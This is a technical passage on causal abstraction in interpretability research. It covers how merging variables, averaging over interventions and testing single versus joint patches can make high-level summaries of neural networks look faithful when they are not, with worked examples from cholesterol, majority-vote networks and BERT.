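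In the other world, the higher HDL level removes 4 points when LDL is 120 but 8 points when LDL is 160, so the interaction is 8 − 16 − 6 + 10 = −4 points. Setting the total to 200 is just as ambiguous as before, because the two worlds differ only where both levels are high.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a more extreme version. Their risks are 40% with both kinds low, 10% with only HDL high, 80% with only LDL high and 30% with both high, which gives an interaction of −20 points. The overall risk is 48% in the population they assume. Moving everyone to a "medium" total could reduce it to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on whether HDL or LDL is the one that is high. They point out that a randomised trial would produce one number without showing that it depended on how the experimenters changed the total.

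### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the requirement that total cholesterol violates. Under the abstract invariance condition, low-level settings that the map merges must have the same high-level effects. In symbols, if τ(v) = τ(v′), then for every context u and every group i,

$$\tau_i\big(f_i(v,u)\big) = \tau_i\big(f_i(v',u)\big),$$

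where fᵢ computes the low-level values of group i from their causes.

Any definition of abstraction built on the commuting equation needs this condition, at least for the interventions the definition allows. "Set LDL to 160 and HDL to 40" and "set LDL to 120 and HDL to 80" both translate into "set the total to 200". The high-level model gives one result for that intervention, but the equation requires it to match two different low-level results.

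The violation does not come from an interaction inside the group, since merging fails in the table above even in the world without interaction. Spirtes and Scheines also give a case where merging works despite an interaction. The risk is 10% when both kinds of cholesterol are low, 30% when only one is high and 80% when both are high. The interaction is +30 points, but total cholesterol still predicts the risk because both ways of reaching a medium total lead to 30%.

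The same merge can be safe for one outcome and unsafe for another. In the example, HDL also causes a separate disease, whose risk is 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. Total cholesterol is ambiguous for that disease even when it is a good variable for heart disease.

Equal average risk is also a weaker requirement than the full condition, which must hold in each context separately. If LDL harms one half of the population and HDL harms the other half equally, the average risks match, but the merged variable gives wrong predictions for individuals. Similarly, two settings of a network can have the same average effect over a dataset but different effects on each prompt.

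One response is to group the low-level states differently. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) builds high-level variables out of classes of low-level states that have the same effects, so interventions on these variables are well defined. But this method would merge nothing in the invented table, since all four risks differ in both worlds. Another response is to restrict the interventions. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how each high-level intervention is carried out. If people change total cholesterol only through diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total causes less error than if any diet is allowed.

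### Averaging over the ways to carry out an intervention

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) accept that a high-level intervention can be ambiguous and assign probabilities to the ways of carrying it out. Their "intervention distribution" for a high-level intervention j assigns a positive probability to every low-level intervention that translates into j and zero to all others.

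Their example is setting a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. But if we know the heater has a fan, we can assign most of the probability to roughly even temperatures.

They then average the distance between the high-level model's predictions and the low-level results over this distribution and over contexts. Suppose a model predicts a 16% risk at a total of 200, which is exactly right when the total rises through LDL and 10 points too high when it rises through HDL. For the same model and the same body, the average error is 1 point if 90% of interventions work through LDL and 9 points if 10% do.

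Opposite errors do not cancel under this measure. A model that predicts 11%, the midpoint, is off by 5 points in either case, so its average error is 5 points however common each case is.

### Xia and Bareinboim's abstraction for lossy maps

Xia and Bareinboim build the averaging into the high-level model itself. Their projected abstraction keeps the merged variable and treats the lost detail as noise. If the low-level model is known, the construction has four steps:

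1. Split the merged variable into the part that τ keeps and a remainder that distinguishes the settings τ merges. For cholesterol, the remainder records which kind is high when the total is 200.
2. Make the remainder a background variable of the high-level model.
3. Give its values the probabilities that the corresponding low-level settings have, given the high-level value and the causes of the merged variable. (A more general version also handles hidden common causes.)
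4. For each high-level equation, recombine the two parts, apply the low-level equation and then apply τ.

Their main example is about insurance. Two companies sell three plans, and the chance that a plan approves a claim is 0.9 for plans 1 and 3 and 0.1 for plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, so an analyst merges them. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the first company's cheap plans and 20% of the second's. Choosing a cheap plan now means getting plan 1 or plan 2 at random, with odds that depend on the company. The chance of approval is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

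*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* proves that the constructed model agrees with the low-level model on every high-level question, including questions about what would have happened under a different intervention. This is partly true by definition, because the paper interprets a high-level intervention as a random draw among the low-level settings that match it. The paper acknowledges that other applications may call for a different interpretation. An appendix gives a cholesterol model in which a total of 1 means a disease risk of 0.9 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. Setting the total to 1 under the paper's rule gives a risk of 0.5, which is the risk in neither case.

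The analyst usually doesn't know the low-level model and has only data and a diagram of which variables affect which. Xia and Bareinboim show that merging changes the correct diagram. The company affects approval only through the plan, but once the plan is reduced to "cheap" or "expensive", the diagram needs a direct arrow from company to approval. If a merged variable affects two others, the diagram also needs a link between those two to represent a hidden common cause, because both depend on the same lost detail.

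With these links added, an effect is identifiable (computable from the available data) exactly when standard methods can identify it from the new diagram and the merged data. In the insurance example, the analyst can compute the effect of a cheap plan from records of company, plan type and approval. If 70% of customers use the first company, the effect is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. The extra links may, however, make other effects impossible to identify.

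One test of the new diagram uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits. Odd digits are red 90% of the time, and even digits are blue 90% of the time. About shade, 70% of the blue pictures and 30% of the red ones are light. A label records whether the picture is red, with a 10% error rate. The high-level model reduces each picture to "light" or "dark" and must predict how often the label will be "red" if a picture of a 0 is set to "light". Under these settings the right answer is about 0.14, while an estimate that ignores the digit would be 0.34. Over 10 trials, a neural model with the ordinary diagram failed to learn the right answer. A model with the new diagram became more accurate as the data grew, and had a lower error than a model trained on the full pictures.

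In the second experiment, models generate digit pictures after interventions on the digit. An earlier method by the same researchers does this reasonably well with a 16-dimensional representation of each picture but fails with a single bit. The new method produces good pictures even from one bit because it samples the missing detail. Sampling does not recover the detail of any particular picture, though, and someone who wants to know what one network did on one prompt needs the actual detail.

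### What averaging does to an interaction

In the cholesterol table, merging leaves a single variable where there were two, so the high-level model cannot state an interaction between LDL and HDL. The closest it can come is a bend in the risk curve, meaning that going from 160 to 200 has a different effect from going from 200 to 240. Let p be the share of interventions that reach 200 by raising LDL. The average risk at 200 is then 16p + 6(1 − p), and the bend is

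$$R(240) - 2R(200) + R(160) = I + (1-2p)(16-6),$$

where I is the interaction and everything is in percentage points.

| Share through LDL | Average risk at 200 | Bend when I = 0 | Bend when I = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | +4 | 0 |
| 50% | 11% | 0 | −4 |
| 80% | 14% | −6 | −10 |

The bend equals the interaction only when the two routes are equally common. If one route has a 30% share, the world with an interaction gives risks of 10%, 9% and 8%, which form a straight line. If the same route has an 80% share, the world without an interaction gives 10%, 14% and 12%, so higher total cholesterol seems to raise risk up to 200 and lower it beyond that. The reported effect therefore depends on the chosen distribution as well as on the system.

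Averaging can also create an interaction with something outside the group. In the insurance example, the company makes no difference to approval once the exact plan is fixed. After the merge, switching from the second company to the first raises the approval rate by 0.48 for cheap plans but doesn't change it for expensive ones, so the high-level model has an interaction of 0.48 between company and plan type. This correctly describes random draws, but an analyst who mistook it for a mechanism would look for favouritism that does not exist.

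### Before merging attention heads or features

Interpretability researchers often treat a group of attention heads, or a group of features (directions in activation space that they interpret as concepts), as one variable. This becomes risky when they reduce the group's activations to an average, a count or a label such as "active".

Suppose head A adds 2 to the correct token's logit when active, head B subtracts 1, and the summary records only how many of the two are active. A count of 1 can then mean an effect of +2 or −1. In an interchange intervention, the source input determines which effect occurs, so the choice of source inputs acts as an intervention distribution. If only A is active in a third of the sources and only B in the rest, the average effect is zero and the group looks irrelevant. If only A is active in every source, the group looks helpful.

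A researcher can test for this by finding two inputs for which τ gives the group the same value although its members' activations differ, then copying the whole group's activations from one to the other. The high-level model predicts no change. Since the invariance condition covers every context, the test needs many base inputs, and it should check every output and later variable that the summary includes. A group that does nothing would also pass, so ordinary interchange interventions are still necessary.

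Groups that span several layers also need to be checked for influence in both directions. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes two averages, X̄ (of X₁ and X₂) and Ȳ (of Y₁ and Y₂), where X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Raising X̄ through X₁ changes Ȳ, but raising it through X₂ does not, and changing Ȳ through Y₂ changes X̄. If these four variables were heads in different layers, neither "X̄ causes Ȳ" nor "Ȳ causes X̄" would be an adequate summary.

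The researcher also needs to know whether the members of a group vary separately in the inputs tested. Two heads that always switch on together may pass every test as a group, but those tests don't show what happens when someone disables only one. To find out, the researcher has to set the heads separately as well as together. Ten heads with two states each have 1,024 joint settings, so for large groups the researcher has to choose which settings to test.

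If the merged settings have different effects, the safest remedy is to split the variable. A researcher who keeps it merged should report which source inputs produced the average effect and how widely the effects varied around it.

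## Approximate abstraction: how single tests can pass while joint tests fail

Suppose a network reads one bit, three units each copy that bit, and the output is the units' majority vote. A researcher summarizes the network as copying its input to its output. This summary gives the right output for both inputs. Because it leaves out the units, it also predicts that patching them doesn't change the output.

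To test this, the researcher runs the network on the base input 0, where the units hold 000, and patches in values from the source input 1, where they hold 111. The researcher can patch any of eight subsets of the units.

| Units patched | Resulting values | Network's output | Summary's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| One (three ways) | 100, 010 or 001 | 0 | 0 |
| Two (three ways) | 110, 101 or 011 | 1 | 0 |
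| All three | 111 | 1 | 0 |

The summary is right on all three single patches but wrong on four of the eight subsets. Its worst-case error is 1, the largest possible, since the output is always 0 or 1.

No unit has an effect alone, so the whole effect comes from interactions. For each pair, with the third unit left at 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The three-way interaction is the effect of patching all three units minus the single effects and the pair interactions, or 1 − 0 − 3 = −2. It is negative because each pair is enough to switch the output, so the pair interactions add up to 3, but the output can change by only 1.

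Testing pairs as well as single units would show that this summary is wrong, but with enough copies of the bit, it would pass tests of any fixed size. With 101 copies, for example, it would pass every test that patches 50 or fewer units. Language models contain partial redundancy of this kind, such as the backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit discussed later.

### Worst-case distance

Beckers and colleagues define how far a summary is from exact. The researcher first chooses a metric d on high-level states, which can give more weight to the variables that matter for the purpose at hand. The distance between the two models is then

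$$d_\tau(M_L,M_H)=\min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{i,\,u}\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

The two states inside d are the two sides of the commuting equation from the exact definitions. The maximum is their largest difference over all allowed interventions i and contexts u. The minimum is that largest difference under the best map τ_U between contexts. The summary is a τ-α approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α, and a τ-abstraction if it is 0.

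The majority-vote summary has a distance of 1 if the researcher allows every setting of the units, but 0 if only one unit can be set at a time. Even the worst case over a list of interventions misses this error if the list leaves out joint interventions.

Beckers and colleagues insist on arbitrary interventions because variables sometimes act together, and two models may then differ only when several variables change at once. They contrast their distance with the earlier structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which setting the first affects the second differently in the two models. The structural intervention distance is 0 between the majority network and a network with the same units whose output copies the input directly, because no single intervention distinguishes them. A still older measure counts the arrows on which two causal diagrams differ. It gives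 4 here, but it would give the same number if those arrows hardly mattered.

When contexts have probabilities, there are three ways to soften the worst case. The simplest averages the distance over contexts for each intervention and takes the largest average. Another sets a threshold β and takes the highest probability, across interventions, that the distance reaches β. For example, a summary that is off by 0.01 in every context has the same average distance as one that is off by 1 in 1% of contexts and exact in the rest. With β at 0.5, the first scores 0 on the threshold measure and the second 0.01.

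The last version also averages over an intervention distribution, as in the section on total cholesterol. This can hide joint failures. Under the strict definitions, every patch to an omitted unit translates into "do nothing", so patches to two or three units count as unusual ways of doing nothing. If the researcher assigns these joint patches a total probability of 1%, the majority-vote summary has a distance of at most 0.01.

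### Interchange intervention accuracy is an average

IIA averages over interventions too, so its value depends on which ones the researcher samples. With base 0 and source 1, the majority-vote summary scores 100% on single patches, 0% on pairs, and 50% overall if all eight subsets are equally likely to be patched.

Now suppose that the researcher patches each unit independently with probability p. The chance that the summary is wrong is

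$$0\cdot p + 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The coefficients are the total single effect, the total of the pair interactions, and the three-way interaction. For any number of parts, an interaction among k parts has a weight of pᵏ in the expected output, so when p is small, the expected output mostly reflects single effects. The majority-vote summary is right 97.2% of the time when p is 0.1, 89.6% when p is 0.2, and 50% when p is 0.5.

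Sampling inputs at random makes the summary look even better. If the base and source bits are independent coin flips, they match half the time, and when they match, patching changes nothing. Accuracy then rises to 98.6% for p = 0.1 and 75% for p = 0.5.

### When small errors add up

Researchers often simplify a model in stages, checking each new version against the previous one. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald give an example of how this can go wrong. Two air conditioners have settings from 1 to 100 and affect a temperature that also runs from 1 to 100. The second air conditioner matters only when the first is set to 100. The temperature exceeds 1 in about 39% of cases when both are at 100, in 17% when only the first is at 100, and in 1% otherwise. The interaction is 39 − 17 − 1 + 1 = +22 percentage points.

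One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the influence of the first. Rischel and Weichwald set both machines to 100 and measure the error of each step by the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52, well above their sum of about 0.61. They also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

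They solve this by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how well someone could tell, from one sample, which of two distributions it came from. It runs from 0 to 1 and obeys the triangle inequality. Their abstraction error is the largest such distance over interventions on every subset of the high-level variables, so it includes joint interventions. The error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their errors. In the example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and together they have an error of 0.37. But the guarantee weakens as steps accumulate. Five steps with an error of 0.2 each could reach a total of 1, the maximum distance.

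In the framework of Beckers and colleagues, the total error depends on whether abstraction or simplification comes first. If an exact abstraction is followed by a simplification with error α, the total error is at most α. If the simplification comes first, α can be multiplied by up to the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between the two low-level models' results. For instance, if τ adds up 100 units and the largest error in any one unit is 0.01, the sum can be off by as much as 1.

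They also prove that when each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, every approximate abstraction is an exact abstraction of some altered network with the same variables. For the majority-vote summary, the altered network's output copies the input and ignores the units. The summary's predictions about patching are correct for that network but can be wrong for the original.

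### When zero errors combine into a nonzero one

The guarantee for successive abstractions does not extend to separate interventions within one abstraction. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves the triangle inequality for successive abstractions but gives counterexamples for two other kinds of combination.

A high-level summary can be exactly right about each of two consecutive causal steps and still be far off about their combined effect. Suppose the low-level model has arrows from X to Y, from Y to Z, and directly from X to Z, and the summary drops the direct arrow. Let X be a fair coin, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 when X and Y match and 0 otherwise. In the summary, Z is a fair coin whatever the value of Y. The summary correctly predicts Y when someone sets X. It also correctly predicts Z when someone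 sets Y, because X remains random and matches Y half the time. But when someone sets X and observes Z, Y copies X and Z is always 1, while the summary predicts 1 only half the time.

The other counterexample concerns joint interventions. Two parts are set by separate fair coin flips, and the output is 1 only when they match. In the summary, the output is itself a fair coin flip that neither part affects. Setting either part alone leaves the output at 1 half the time, as the summary predicts, so both single tests show zero error. The joint test fails because setting both parts fixes the output, while the summary still predicts a 1 half the time.

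Zennaro and colleagues point out that researchers can't work out the error of a combined intervention from the errors of its parts. The full worst-case measure considers every pair of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables, one to intervene on and one to observe. There are 50 such pairs for four variables and 57,002 for ten, before counting the values each variable can take.

One way to run fewer tests is to test each variable only while setting all its direct causes together. This requires at most one test per variable but still includes the joint settings on which each equation depends. Testing more interventions can also make an abstraction worse for a particular purpose. In a simulation with a toy model of lung cancer, Zennaro and colleagues chose abstractions by minimizing the worst error over different sets of interventions. With the smaller set, the cancer risks in the two models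 differed by 12 to 18 percentage points under the interventions of interest. With a larger set, they differed by 22 to 28 points, because the chosen abstraction was a compromise among many interventions.

### Three tests and the combinations they change

Interpretability researchers have several ways to test a hypothesis about a network, and each changes different combinations of parts.

Interchange interventions set the parts that the high-level model includes and usually let the omitted parts respond as they normally would. Early versions changed one high-level variable at a time, while later ones can change several.

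Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a network by making only changes that should not affect the network's behavior if the hypothesis is true. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects even inputs. The researcher runs the network on one even input, replaces the component's activation with its activation on another even input, and expects the same output. Parts that the hypothesis omits receive activations from a random input. According to Geiger and colleagues, the procedure does this recursively for every connection in the network, so it changes far more at once than most patching experiments.

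It also splits the network into a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every path to the output. Suppose component B sends information to component C and also directly to the output. After the split, C can receive B's value from one input while the output receives B's value from another. Patching B as a whole cannot produce such mixtures. However, the number of paths grows exponentially, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses. That paper's search algorithm considers only whether each connection matters, and it fills all the connections that don't matter with values from the same second input.

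A locally consistent abstraction needs to be right only one step ahead, so the test does not follow the effects of a change further through the network. The researcher uses τ to translate the activations that feed into a component, then checks whether the high-level equation gives the same value as translating the component's actual result. Unlike the other two methods, this requires an explicit τ, which can be learned from data, and it compares intermediate values as well as the output.

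The table shows how much these choices matter in the majority-vote network. It compares three hypotheses about which units determine the output. Inputs are fair coin flips, and each score is the share of cases in which the hypothesis passes.

| Units in the hypothesis | Interchange, one unit at a time | Interchange, all included units together | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency on ordinary inputs |
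|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Units 1 and 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hypothesis "the output copies unit 1" gets a perfect local consistency score because all three units agree on every ordinary input. If the researcher draws each unit's value from a separate input, the scores in the first two rows fall to 75%. The first hypothesis scores 50% under causal scrubbing because both omitted units are filled from the same random input, so they agree with each other and can outvote unit 1. If each omitted unit had its own random input, the score would be 75%.

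The hypothesis with two units passes causal scrubbing because units 1 and 2 should both carry the input bit, so the procedure never makes them disagree. Unit 3 decides the vote only when they disagree. Patching one unit at a time exposes the problem. Unit 1 can hold 0 while unit 2 holds 1 either because the base was 1 and the researcher patched unit 1, or because the base was 0 and the researcher patched unit 2. The network outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no equation that computes the output from these two units alone can be right both times. Patching both units together gives a perfect score, so joint tests can't replace single ones either.

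*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks the methods from strictest to most permissive as full causal abstraction, locally consistent abstractions and causal scrubbing. The first row of the table contradicts that ranking, since the hypothesis fails causal scrubbing but passes local consistency. A hypothesis can pass any one of the three tests and fail another.

### Hypotheses on which the tests disagree

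A summary can also describe a division of labour that the network doesn't have. For example, a network might have five units that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, with the majority deciding the output. In the summary, two units check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is true when at least four checks succeed. This summary passes every interchange intervention on a single unit, because changing one unit never changes the output of the network, where the other four still agree, or of the summary, where the threshold is four.

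Patching two units is enough to expose the error. Suppose the base is 7, the source is 1, and we patch the two units that supposedly check for "at least 5". The summary then has three successes and predicts false, but the network still has three votes for true. Causal scrubbing also detects the error. The original network always outputs true on 7, but when the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, the scrubbed network does so only 11 times in 16.

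In other cases causal scrubbing is too lenient. For example, someone might claim that the location holding x + y in the network that adds x, y and z stores all three digits separately. Causal scrubbing can then replace its activations only with those from an input that has the same three digits. This changes nothing, so the claim passes. An interchange intervention from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) refutes the claim, because it implies an output of 15 and the network gives 12.

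*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a subtler case from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues. A model computes 1/x₀ at one step, where x₀ is always positive, and a rival interpretation replaces 1/x₀ with x₀. Both carry the same information, so causal scrubbing gives both interpretations a perfect score. The paper's own axioms can distinguish the two interpretations if τ is limited to linear functions.

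Tests that check only outputs can also miss invented mechanisms. If a network's output is constant, a summary can include any imaginary circuit before the output and still pass both interchange interventions and causal scrubbing. Local consistency would detect the mismatch in the intermediate values, but it can miss mechanisms that never act on ordinary inputs. For example, it can pass the claim that a component is constant if the component has the same value on every input in the dataset, even if unusual activations would change it. A test that follows effects further downstream may produce those activations.

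Errors can also cancel in an average. Causal scrubbing compares the network's average score before and after the replacements, while the other methods measure the error on each input before averaging. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and scrubbing swaps the two values. The average stays at 2, so the hypothesis passes even though the loss has changed on every prompt. An interaction that is positive on half the prompts and equally negative on the rest also averages to zero.

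The tests also give different results for hypotheses that are almost right. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum with high-precision numbers, while a summary runs the same equations with less precision. Each step is nearly exact, so the local consistency error is small. Over a long simulation, the rounding errors grow until the two outputs are unrelated, and the summary fails both of the other tests.

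Good circuits can be hard to validate by stricter methods. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in models with few nonzero weights, but even these don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. In early results, meeting just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing mean ablation, which replaces each omitted activation with its average. The researchers used mean ablation instead, and also checked that removing the parts they considered important destroyed performance. They argue that the unrealistic activations mean ablation creates should harm a model much more often than help it. That is a plausible defense of using it to test whether the circuit is sufficient, but mean ablation holds the omitted parts at one joint setting, so it can't show how their other settings would interact with the circuit.

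### What a certified score covers

A score from a few thousand interventions is also an estimate, and researchers often monitor it or look for failures during the run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds statistical guarantees to such tests. The researcher states in advance how to sample inputs and interventions, and chooses a scoring measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then gives an interval for the true average score under that sampling plan. With 95% confidence, the interval contains the true average at every point in the run, so the researcher can check it repeatedly and stop at any time. The researcher can also test suspected failures more often, as long as the results are reweighted to match the original sampling plan.

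Asiaee tested reduced versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version kept half of the 512 units in a hidden layer, choosing the 256 whose activations varied most. Each trial used two images, and each of the 256 units had probability p of having its activation on the first image replaced by its activation on the second. Asiaee made the same replacements in the full network and compared the two networks' predicted digits.

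The two networks agreed in 99.0% of trials when p was 0.1, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When p was 0.5, they agreed in only 68.9%, and none of the 12 reduced networks reached the 90% threshold. The best-scoring method can also depend on p. Among versions that kept 128 units, one that replaced the missing units with learned approximations scored 95.6% at p = 0.1, while one that simply kept the most variable units scored 91.7%. At p = 0.5, they scored 48.3% and 49.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

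These guarantees concern an average, so they limit the error on a particular intervention only if the sampling rule chooses it often enough. If the average error is at most ε and an intervention has probability q, the error on that intervention is at most ε/q. In the majority-vote example with eight equally likely subsets, a certified accuracy of 95% would limit the error rate on any one subset to 0.05 ÷ 0.125 = 40%. With p = 0.1, a given pair has a probability of only 0.009, so the summary could be wrong about that pair every time and still meet the 95% guarantee. The majority-vote summary could receive this certificate, since it is right 97.2% of the time. With 256 units, nearly every specific combination is so rare that the average puts no useful limit on its error.

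Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe, and notes that certification does not settle whether a summary captures the right causal structure. In each trial, all the replacement activations came from the same second image, so the certified scores for the digit network do not cover combinations of activations from several images.

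## Natural language inference in BERT: testing one variable, then several

The 2021 study in which Geiger and colleagues introduced the digit adder also left many combinations of activations untested. In the main experiment, they searched a language model for each of an algorithm's many intermediate steps, one at a time. Researchers have since added tests that change several steps together, which help clarify what the original tests established.

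### The 2021 experiment

In natural language inference, a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Geiger and colleagues used the MQNLI dataset, whose sentences all follow one template. The subject and the object each have a quantifier ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), an optional adjective and a noun. An optional negation, an optional adverb and a verb come between them. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread".

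The parts of such sentences interact strongly. "Some angry baker sings" entails "some baker sings", but not the other way round. With "every", the direction reverses, so "every baker sings" entails "every angry baker sings". If entailment counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the interaction between the quantifier and the relation between the two noun phrases has size 2, as in the equality example at the start.

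The high-level model is a tree that compares each word in the premise with the word in the same place in the hypothesis, then combines the results phrase by phrase. The adjectives and nouns of the object determine one of four relations between the two object noun phrases: same meaning, more specific, more general or unrelated. The tree combines that relation with the verb phrase and the object's quantifier, then with the negation, and finally with the subject to produce the label.

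BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018, labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly after fine-tuning. The baseline, a bidirectional LSTM (an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions), scored 46.3% on the test set, although it labelled 99.4% of its training examples correctly. Part of the difference comes from BERT's pretrained weights, because the LSTM started from random weights, and BERT scores about 49% when it does too.

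The training also taught the steps of the tree fairly directly. Each full example came with the matching pairs of phrases, labelled with the relations that the tree assigns to them. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues report that BERT's test accuracy falls to 54.5% without these phrase pairs. So the experiment tested whether BERT had learned a structure that it was explicitly trained on, which is easier than finding one that arose without such training.

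For each node of the tree, they reduced the high-level model to the inputs, the output and that node. They then tested dozens of locations in BERT where the node's value might be stored, each the activation vector of one token at one layer. At each location, they ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly.

IIA came a year later, so they instead looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions and at least one swap changed the predicted label. The table gives the size of that set, as a share of the 1,000 examples, for eight of the 13 nodes they reported.

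| Node | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjective | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifier | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Predicate with its negation | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Verb phrase | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject noun | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best place for the object noun phrase was at the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective. The results are a good argument for testing by intervention, because a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations) could recover the relation at nearly all the places tested, but only a few of those places affected the label in the way the tree predicts.

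The percentages count examples, so a set of 383 examples contains only 14.6% of the ordered pairs, though some pairs outside it will also pass. Requiring a single swap to change the label is a weak condition, because the tree may predict no change for most of the other swaps, and a place in the network with no effect on the label would pass those. Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 versions of the object noun phrase node with words added or dropped. All of them gave smaller sets, but some came close. The version that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer.

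### What the separate tests left open

Testing one node does cover some interactions. The object noun phrase relation comes from the source and the rest of the sentence comes from the base, so the tests can include bases with different quantifiers. For the combinations that occur in the set of 383, BERT handles the dependence between this relation and the other words as the tree predicts.

The tests do not show that the nodes work together. Geiger and colleagues chose a separate set of examples for each node, and the 383 for the object noun phrase may have none in common with the 214 for negation. They also compared only the final label, and did not check whether changing the value at the object noun phrase's location also changes the value at the predicate's location, as it should if the first feeds the second.

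If BERT had a second route from the object noun phrase to the label that bypassed the predicate node, some swaps of the predicate node would fail because the base's noun phrase would still affect the answer. But the search for the largest passing set discards failures, so the predicate node's score of 11.8% could reflect such a route, a badly chosen location, or something else.

Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that the existing theory of interchange interventions supported only high-level models with a single intermediate variable.

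### When varying the base input is enough

The 2021 paper argues that once every swap of S₁ alone and of w alone succeeds in the adder, there are no other interventions to test. That is true of the network it defines in an appendix, whose output is just the sum of the values at the two locations.

Suppose we run the network on the base (1, 2, 3) and patch in S₁ = 9 from the source (4, 5, 6) and w = 9 from the source (7, 8, 9). The small model predicts 18. We can produce the same two activations with a single swap by running the network on (7, 8, 9) and patching only S₁ from (4, 5, 6). If nothing else reaches the output, the two runs must give the same answer. Single swaps then cover every combination of S₁ and w, as long as we try every base with every source and patching one location doesn't alter the other.

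This argument fails if the network has a third route to the output. Suppose a network should compute p AND q. Part A holds p, part B holds q, and part C keeps a copy of both. The network outputs A AND B unless A and B both differ from the copy, in which case it uses the copy. Swapping only one part always gives the output the small model predicts, whatever the base, because A and B never both differ from the copy. But if the base has p = q = 0 and we set both A and B to 1, the small model predicts 1 and the network outputs 0, so the small model has an interaction of +1 here that the network lacks.

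Transformers nearly always have such routes. When Geiger and colleagues patched one token's vector at BERT's fourth layer, all the other tokens' vectors still came from the base input.

Correlated inputs can hide an interaction even without a third route. If four yes/no variables always agree in the available inputs, single swaps can produce the two states in which all four agree and the eight in which one differs from the rest, but not the six in which they split two against two. Single swaps would therefore miss an interaction that appears only in those six states. Two such variables don't have this problem, because single swaps reach all four of their states. The problem matters most for high-level models with many parts, such as the MQNLI tree.

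### Taking each variable from its own source

A multi-source interchange intervention tests the combinations directly. The researcher runs the network on one base input and several source inputs, then replaces the base activations at each variable's location with those from that variable's source. The locations must not overlap.

The number of possible tests rises quickly with the number of variables swapped. Geiger, Potts and Icard return to the hierarchical equality task, which asks whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both unmatched. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one pair's relation and 81³ = 531,441 ways to swap both from separate sources. An IIA averaged over all these tests therefore mostly measures joint swaps.

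In their example, the high-level model passes every test, single and joint. They had trained the network to behave this way under interchange interventions, so the result shows that the definition can be met and checked in full, but it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such networks.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 method assumed that each variable occupies its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for directions in activation space, each of which can involve many neurons.

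They explain the idea with a network that computes p AND q using two hidden neurons. The weights rotate the input by 20°, so each neuron mixes p and q. The network outputs "true" when the sum of the two neurons exceeds 1.8. In the example, only q is true in the base input, and both p and q are true in the source input.

| Neurons taken from the source | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.20 | False |
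| First | −0.26 | False |
| Second | −0.86 | False |
| Both | +0.08 | True |

The two neurons have an interaction of +1 in their effect on the answer, although the inputs differ only in p. Rotating the activations back by 20° makes one coordinate p and the other q. Swapping the p coordinate alone then gives "true", and swapping the q coordinate changes nothing, so the interaction for this pair of inputs is zero. Whether two parts interact can therefore depend on how the researcher divides the activations.

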